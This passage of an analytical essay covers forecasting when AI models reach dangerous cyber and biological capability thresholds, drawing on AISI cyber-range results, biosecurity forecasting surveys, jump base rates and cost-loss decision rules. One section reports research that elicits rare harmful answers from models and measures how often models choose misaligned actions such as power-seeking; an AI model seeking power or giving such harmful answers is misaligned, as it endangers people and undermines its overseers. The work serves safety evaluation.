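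Someone also has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached only the lower threshold. No test score corresponds exactly to replacing a rare expert, so anyone who forecasts a date for the higher threshold is partly forecasting Anthropic's judgement.

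A LessWrong post, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, argues that asking only whether a model has reached the final threshold biases the judgement, because every missing piece of evidence counts in favour of "not crossed". The post proposes intermediate levels with triggers that the company commits to in advance. Partial evidence would then lead to stronger precautions unless the company could justify doing without them. Forecasters would also have more crossings to check their forecasts against.

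According to Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the company's critical capability levels. But the model had improved so much at cyber tasks that Google started testing more often and sped up its work on protections. On AI research tasks, the model did worse than human experts on average, but its best attempts beat the best expert solutions in two cases. How close that is to a threshold depends on whether the threshold refers to typical attempts or the best ones.

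Tests also give only a lower bound on what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, limits each attempt at its standard cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. It allowed up to 100 million tokens in more complex tests and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. The date testers first see a success is therefore the latest date the capability could have appeared, and it may have existed for months by then.

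Many results also stay private, at least for a while. In February 2026, AISI estimated internally that cyber ability was growing much faster than it had thought. It posted about the estimate after two new models had exceeded it.

### A cyber trend that kept speeding up

AISI measures cyber ability with a time horizon like METR's, based on how long tasks take human experts. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

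In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth in a year. Its February estimate, measured since late 2024, was a doubling every 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth in a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trends.

Eight hours is almost five doublings from 16 minutes, which would take more than three years at the November rate and nearly two at the February rate. Yet Mythos Preview, announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, solved all six of AISI's tasks lasting eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the limit.

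These scores don't give a precise horizon. By the formula for short records, six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61% on tasks of that length, so they don't establish an 80% horizon of eight hours. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and it had few human timings for its six longest tasks. AISI could not tell whether the two models' results were an isolated break from the trend or part of a faster one.

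AISI says its curve is "not a future prediction", so calling this a failed forecast would be unfair. But anyone who used the curve to plan would have been unprepared, and the usual checks would not have revealed the problem. When AISI tested its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. As with the Parkfield earthquake, the narrow range around the fitted line didn't allow for a change in the trend itself.

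### What should a trend forecaster have expected of Mythos Preview?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own systems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

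A forecaster who extended this trend in March should have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview in about November 2026. She would have been right that one was coming within the year, but her date would have been seven months too late. Protections planned for November would not have been ready when the model arrived in April.

She should also have expected a few models to land well above the trend line. Suppose new models scatter around a trend with a standard deviation of three months. Any given model then has about a 1% chance of being at least seven months ahead, but there is about a 9% chance that at least one of ten models will be that far ahead. Epoch AI's range reflects uncertainty about the size of the lead, so it can't be used to estimate how often such leads occur. The trend had also been running for little more than a year.

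The forecaster in this example benefits unfairly from evidence that didn't exist in March. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, so they hid the difference between the two. Much of the measured lead comes from harder benchmarks, some of them released later. A forecaster using the older tests could have predicted scores near the maximum without learning anything about the size of the jump.

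It was also unclear which model people meant. Some testers had an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while others had the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners. AISI also found that a later version was stronger. It solved both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish, including one that no earlier model had solved. A forecaster who counts only new releases would miss an improvement like this.

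The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the increase may be due more to spending than to ability. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, and curl's lead developer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. However, those tools had already searched the same code, which made this a hard test. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview and earlier models were all very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

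A forecaster who had predicted "a jump in AI hacking ability" for April 2026 could therefore claim a clear success on exploiting flaws but only a doubtful one on finding them. A fair score would depend on which of the two she had specified beforehand.

### From no successes to no failures

After models solved its earlier ranges, AISI built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

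KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports counts of twelve out of twelve for GPT-6.2 Astra and eleven out of eleven for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended early because of a technical problem. OpenAI released all three models between July and November 2026. Zero Energy took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026), AISI had expected it to last for some time.

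GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was zero, so a forecaster who had seen only that rate would have had little to extrapolate from. Records of how far each attempt got might have helped, for the same reason that partial scores help on long tasks.

Zero Energy is also relevant to an official forecast. In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which called fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks "unlikely to 2027". The NCSC said skilled people would still have to be involved. By December 2026, models were attacking a well-protected simulated network from start to finish without human help.

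Whether this makes the forecast wrong is a matter of judgement. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no security team watching it, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. KBY Technologies quotes the NCSC as warning that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The NCSC's forecast was also about attacks, whereas this was a test in a simulation. Even a clear miss would be only moderate evidence against the forecasters if "unlikely" meant a 30% chance. The forecasters also said in the same assessment that technical surprise was likely.

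The NCSC has changed its view. It described the results as *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (2026) and now says that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

### Biology forecasts missed in both directions

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would reach various capabilities. One of these capabilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped write the test's 322 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work.

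Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. By then, models could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological risks, another of the capabilities in the survey.

Missing by five years or more is a serious error, but the sample is biased towards forecasts that were too late. If a capability arrives before the forecast date, people can see the error at once, but nobody can show that a forecast of 2032 was too early until 2032 has passed. So the first errors found in long-range forecasts will nearly all be dates that were too late, even if the forecasters were just as likely to choose dates that were too early.

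A second set of forecasts had a fixed end date, which avoids this problem. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, ran an eight-week randomised trial in 2025 with 153 novices. All of them had internet access, and half could also use leading AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The trial's main measure was the share of participants who completed three core laboratory tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the outcome with forecasts that 77 people made before the results came in.

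| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

This time the forecasters overestimated AI. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, whereas superforecasters had been less accurate than the experts on the benchmark questions described earlier. The groups are small, so neither ranking is reliable.

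The trial also had few events, with about five successes without AI and four with it. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, there would have been practically no chance of so few successes, so the median forecast was clearly wrong. But the result is still compatible with a true rate of 11%, which would be a substantial improvement on 6.6%. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

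The two sets of results are compatible. AI models became good at answering written questions about laboratory work sooner than experts expected, but they helped novices do the work itself less than expected. A forecaster who treats the written test as a measure of danger could predict exactly when models will reach a given score and still be wrong about the danger.

Forecasts of the danger itself are almost impossible to check. In the institute's first study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. It would take about 250 years without such an epidemic to favour 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to 1. AI did match the virologists, yet the median in the later survey was again 0.3%. This is a reason to be careful with what people say they would believe if a threshold were crossed, though it isn't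 a direct contradiction, because the two surveys asked different people and defined the event slightly differently.

### Forecasting rare outputs from a finished model

Some dangerous behaviour is easier to forecast because the model already exists. Suppose a company sends a new model 1,000 requests for dangerous information and it refuses them all. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers per million such requests.

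Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same requests. A model's answers vary, so a request that it refused once might succeed on the thousandth try. They call the chance that a request produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so these are what they forecast:

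1. They take a sample of requests, such as 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each. They can often calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each token, or else they sample many answers.
2. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
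4. They extend the line to requests too rare to appear in the sample.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume it is the one called Gumbel, for which the line is approximately straight. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, this gives a power law:

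−log Q(n) = k · n^(−c)

Here k and c are numbers fitted to the sample. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-billion chance of success (10^−9), and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase, the worst request in 10,000 has a chance of 10^−4, and the worst in 100,000 has a chance of about 1 in 500. The company could therefore predict a failure after release even if it never saw one in its tests.

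Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this method on the company's models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the requests instead of concentrating on the highest. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
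|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of requests above a chosen probability, from 1,000 tests | 6 times | 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 tests | 20 times | 320 times |

An average error of 50 times is less severe than it sounds, because these probabilities range over many orders of magnitude and a few very bad forecasts raise the average. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Forecasts that are too low are more worrying than those that are too high, because they give a developer false reassurance.

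They also forecast how often models would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. The gap was smaller, with errors of 14 and 18 points, on questions where no request in the sample had pushed that probability above 50%, which are the ones a developer most needs to forecast.

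These results come from a backtest on held-out data. The "deployments" were sets of up to several hundred thousand requests that the researchers had already generated, at most about a thousand times larger than the test samples. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of requests, but they didn't test this. They also assumed that requests after release would be of the same kind as those in the test, but real attackers change their approach when something fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so the forecast depends a good deal on which requests are in the sample.

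Forecasting a new ability is a different problem from the one Jones and colleagues studied. They could generate as many cases as their budget allowed, and the behaviour already occurred with a low probability. A model that can't yet plan an attack may have no such probability to measure, and testing it on a million more requests wouldn't show what its successor will be able to do.

### How much warning do trends and tests give?

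The case for relying on trends is that no other method has done better. Expert forecasts for the virology test were off by at least five years, and testing today's model can't by itself predict when the next one will arrive. AISI's figures changed a lot, but the direction of the trend never did, and METR's data on software tasks implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI uses this to argue for investing in cyber defences now, while accepting that the trend can't show when AI will reach a particular threshold.

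The opposing concern is that tests may miss a sudden change. The Zero Energy results support this concern, at least for tests that record only success or failure. A company reassured by its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol would have been wrong about the next model.

Judging by the record of 2026, the trends were accurate enough to show that strong cyber abilities were probably about a year away, which is a reason to prepare early. But they were not accurate enough to justify waiting until a forecast date, or skipping tests of a new model because the trend put it below a threshold. How much extra time to allow depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. After Mythos Preview, a margin of a month or two seems too small.

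Forecasts are more reliable once one company has reached a capability and the question is when others will follow. AISI's work suggests that models with publicly available weights trail the best ones by four to six months, and the NCSC therefore expects them to reach similar cyber ability during 2027. This forecast depends only on the lag staying roughly the same, not on anyone foreseeing a jump, and anyone can check it by the end of 2027.

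## How can a backtest be turned into a probability?

A company deciding whether to prepare for a dangerous capability needs a probability, even if its only evidence is a trend that has held so far. Suppose a trend has fitted eight years of AI progress without a jump, and extending it gives a 5% chance that some AI model will cross a dangerous threshold within two years. This figure assumes the trend continues, so the forecaster also has to allow for a jump.

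### Adding the chance of a jump

After n years without a jump, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of at least one jump in the next m years as

m/(n + m + 1)

After eight quiet years, this gives a 10% chance of a jump in the next year and an 18% chance in the next two years. The record is also compatible with a yearly chance as high as 31%, by the 5% standard used earlier for short records.

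The forecaster also has to estimate how likely a jump would be to carry a model over the threshold. If she puts this at one half, the combined chance of crossing is

82% × 5% + 18% × 50% ≈ 13%

Jumps contribute about 9 of the 13 percentage points, so she would gain little by refining the trend model. Even if a better model cut the 5% to 0.1%, the combined figure would still be about 9%.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to scientific risk estimates in general. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from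 the possibility of a mistake.

Ord and colleagues argue that an estimate close to zero has little room to fall. Allowing for errors in the trend therefore tends to raise such an estimate, even though AI progress could also slow down. In the AI example, a complete halt in progress could remove at most 5 percentage points, while a jump could add far more. If the trend had given a 95% chance of crossing, allowing for errors would lower the estimate.

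### Changing the inputs

The 13% depends heavily on how the forecaster reads the eight years.

| Assumption | Chance of a jump within two years | Combined chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule with eight quiet years | 18% | 13% |
| The other common prior, which adds half a success and half a failure | 10% | 10% |
| Only two of the eight years are a real test | 40% | 23% |
| One of the eight years counts as a jump | 35% | 21% |
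| The highest yearly rate not ruled out (31%) | 53% | 29% |

The third row is for a forecaster who tried many curves and kept the one that best fit the first six years, so only the last two years test it. The fourth row applies if one of the years would count as a jump under a lower but equally reasonable threshold.

Her choice to count in years rather than months hardly matters. With 96 quiet months, the chance of a jump in the next 24 months would be 20% instead of 18%.

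The chance that a jump would cross the threshold matters about as much as the chance of a jump. If the chance of crossing is 20% instead of 50%, the combined figure falls from 13% to 8%, and if it is 90%, the combined figure rises to 20%. Eight years without a jump provide no evidence about how large a jump would be. She also can't take an agreed figure from experts, because researchers disagree about how unpredictable leaps in capability are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

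### How often do other technologies jump?

A forecaster with so little data on AI can look at other technologies. AI Impacts, a research group, did this over several years and published its results in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last substantially updated in 2020. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate had arrived at once:

size of jump = (new value − last value)/(earlier progress per year) − years since the last value

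For example, suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. For trends that had grown exponentially, the researchers compared the new value with exponential growth instead.

They called a jump substantial if it was at least 10 years and large if it was at least 100. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. Their main results were:

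| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends investigated | 38 |
| Trends with a substantial jump | 20 |
| Trends with a large jump | 15 |
| Trends with a large, robust jump | 12 |
| Events that caused a large, robust jump | 10 |

The ten events include the first nuclear weapons, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic and the first non-stop transatlantic flight. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps.

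*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the average frequency of large, robust jumps as about 0.1% per trend per year. But these jumps made up 1.4% of new data points and 14% of all progress. The yearly rate is low partly because some trends cover thousands of years in which little happened.

The forecast depends heavily on which of these rates the forecaster uses. At 0.1% a year, jumps barely matter, and the chance of crossing the threshold within two years is 5.1%. If she instead expects eight record-setting models in that time and gives each a 1.4% chance of being a jump, the chance of crossing is about 10%.

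The survey was not designed to measure how common jumps are. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, partly by offering a reward, and chose among them without a formal procedure, favouring cases with data that were easy to find. The group therefore describes its figures as a loose upper limit on how often similar trends jump.

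For AI, though, these figures could easily be too low, because AI Impacts counts only very large jumps. If time horizons double every seven months, as in METR's original trend, a jump of ten years' progress would multiply the horizon by more than 100,000. Claude Mythos Preview was only about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, yet that was enough to upset a company's plans.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors were presumably not looking for jumps, and judged each after some quick reading. He thought 19 had shown a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He classed 12 of the jumps as big, and guessed that four of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

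Among the technologies with big jumps, the average wait from first mention to first jump was 1,055 years, which implies a rate of about 0.1% a year. When Sempere left out printing and started counting no earlier than 1750, the wait fell to 88 years, or a rate of about 1% a year. These two choices therefore changed the rate tenfold. For AI, he tentatively estimated a 30% chance that it is the kind of technology that ever has a large, robust jump, and a 2% yearly rate if it is. In the running example, this gives a 5.5% chance of crossing the threshold. He made the adjustment by judgement and expected he might change it substantially with more thought.

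Progress may also not return to its earlier rate after a jump. Fifteen of AI Impacts' trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a model that jumps to just below a threshold might soon be followed by one that crosses it.

### Are the numbers arbitrary?

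The forecaster has guessed several of her inputs, and a sceptic could fairly object to that. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials behind their warnings about its launch. Because doing nothing is also a choice, risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities.

This is a good reason to make an estimate, but it doesn't make any particular estimate right. Anyone can make a worry sound serious by giving it a 1% chance and pointing to the enormous harm it could cause. The forecaster should therefore publish each input separately, so readers can replace the ones they reject. Someone who thinks an 18% chance of a jump is too high can put in 2% and get a combined figure of 6%.

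### Can a mechanism justify more confidence?

The opposite complaint is that counting quiet years ignores what people know about how AI progress happens. Laplace himself made the same point about sunrises in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902). From 5,000 years of sunrises, he calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, but added that the odds are far better for someone who understands what causes day and night.

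Google DeepMind makes an argument of this kind about AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Thousands of researchers work on many separate problems. If AI needs solutions to all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the solutions can replace each other, progress is the sum of many small contributions, and the variations in them partly average out. For example, if 100 equal and independent contributions each varied by 50% from year to year, their sum would vary by only about 5%. Google DeepMind combines this argument with AI Impacts' survey and concludes that large jumps in general ability are unlikely.

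The conclusion might not hold if a completely new approach replaced current methods. It also concerns progress relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, so progress could still accelerate suddenly over time if AI automates research. A company preparing protections has to plan by calendar date, so it would experience such an acceleration as a jump.

Google DeepMind also argues that even on single tasks, models almost never go from chance level to above 90% in one step of scaling. The later Zero Energy results are an exception, because one model never succeeded and its successors always did. Google DeepMind allows for sudden gains in narrow skills, but attacking computer networks is a narrow skill that can do great harm.

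A mechanism can also be a reason to expect a jump. Grace gives the example of an unpowered missile, which can cross the Atlantic only if it is travelling at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any plane of the 1950s. The first one to cross therefore had to break the speed record by a wide margin. People could have predicted this jump by following the progress of rockets, but not by counting the years without a jump in the transatlantic speed record.

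For AI, the main mechanism of this kind is automated research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models two kinds of progress: AI systems becoming able to do more research tasks, and needing less computing power for the tasks they can already do. If both improve fast enough, progress keeps accelerating even without more computing power or human researchers. This happened in 49% of the simulations. The figure has no date attached, so it can't be used as a yearly chance of a jump. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains alone also accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result. Still, the result is a reason to give less weight to quiet years in which AI did little of the research.

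*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) proposed another mechanism, in which AI ability is the sum of two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for reasoning. It predicted that ability would soon level off unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrived. By November, METR's doubling time had instead shortened. The model explained past progress plausibly but forecast poorly, as the physical model of the Parkfield fault had.

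The forecaster can include a mechanism in her estimate without trusting it completely. Suppose she finds Google DeepMind's argument as convincing as having seen 50 earlier years with only one jump. Adding the eight quiet years gives a 3.4% chance of a jump in the next two. If she is 80% confident in the argument, and would otherwise use Laplace's 18%, her chance of a jump is

80% × 3.4% + 20% × 18% ≈ 6%

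The combined chance of crossing the threshold is then about 8%, down from 13%. More than half of that 8% comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

### When is the probability high enough to act?

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when to take precautions. *GenCast* (2023), a paper about an AI weather model, traces the underlying method to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. If precautions cost C and prevent a loss of L, Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, recommend taking them when

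probability of the event > C/L

Suppose protections against a dangerous capability would cost a company $10 million and prevent $100 million of damage if the capability appeared. The company should buy them if the probability of that is above 10%. The trend alone gives 5%, so a company relying on it would wait. Including the chance of a jump raises the probability to 13% and the expected damage to about $13 million, which is more than the protections cost.

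The choice of prior matters here because the other common prior gives just under 10%, but in many cases it won't matter. If the protections cost only $1 million, the company should buy them even at the trend's 5%. If they cost $40 million, none of the probabilities in the earlier table would be high enough to justify buying them. If the protections prevented only half the damage, the probability would have to be twice as high to justify the same cost.

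Since the costs are unequal, a company can be right to prepare for something that probably won't happen. At a probability of 13%, it would buy protections it didn't need about seven times out of eight, but that would not show that the decision was wrong.

The rule minimises average loss, but a company or government may care more about avoiding a disaster. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, analyses 30 days, each with a 1 in 30 chance of a damaging event, where protection costs a tenth of the damage. The warning system has a fixed level of skill, so it can catch more events only by raising more false alarms.

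| Aim | False alarms on quiet days | Events caught | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 8% | 47% | 0.81 |
| Lowest risk of very large losses | 23% | 75% | 0.99 |
| No warnings | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

The losses are given as multiples of the damage from one unprotected event. Someone guarding against very large losses should accept almost three times as many false alarms, even though this makes the average loss barely lower than with no warnings.

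The rule becomes less useful when people treat the possible loss as almost unlimited, because any probability in the table would then justify almost any precaution and the forecast would no longer affect the decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed chances of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the worry about tiny probabilities, but a company still needs evidence of how much harm its precautions would prevent.

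### Which tests would justify more weight?

Dated forecasts on new cases are the most valuable test, because nobody can fit a method to outcomes that haven't happened yet. But quiet years add evidence slowly, and eight more would lower the combined figure only from 13% to 10%. Correctly forecasting a jump would add much more. If the method gave a 50% chance of a jump in the year one happened and Laplace's rule gave 10%, that year would favour the method by 5 to 1.

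The next step is to compare the forecasts with a simple baseline. Palmer and Richardson score weather forecasts on a scale where 0 is the value of knowing only the base rate and 1 is the value of a perfect forecast. For rain in Europe in summer 2014, a single detailed forecast had no value above the base rate for people who would act at very low or very high probabilities. A set of forecasts that produced probabilities was useful to many more people. Similarly, a yes-or-no forecast of capability jumps, even one that was usually right, could be no more useful than the base rate to a company that would act at a low probability.

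Stephenson also derives how good a warning method must be to beat never acting:

H/F > (r/(1 − r)) × ((1 − s)/s)

H is the share of events the method catches, F is the share of quiet periods with a false alarm, r is C/L and s is the base rate. If jumps have a 1% yearly chance and r is 10%, H must be at least 11 times F. A method that catches half the jumps can therefore raise false alarms in at most about 4.5% of quiet years. By the rule of three, establishing a rate that low would take about 66 quiet years without a false alarm.

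A full list of the models tried is less useful than either of these because it adds no new outcomes, but it helps readers judge how much weight to give the existing ones. In the running example, readers could use it to decide whether to treat the record as eight years of evidence or only two, and so whether to use 13% or 23%.

The last test is to repeat the analysis with every reasonable choice of data, curve and definition, which can show that a result depends on one of those choices. For example, the steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the trend for British warships. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a faster-than-exponential curve that fitted the warships better.

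Agreement between the different versions would be weaker evidence than a successful new forecast, because the versions all use the same past data and the analyst decides which choices are reasonable. A curve that fits the past better can also still forecast badly. The curve that made the *Great Eastern* look least surprising implied that ships would become infinitely large by the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a larger ship for another forty years.
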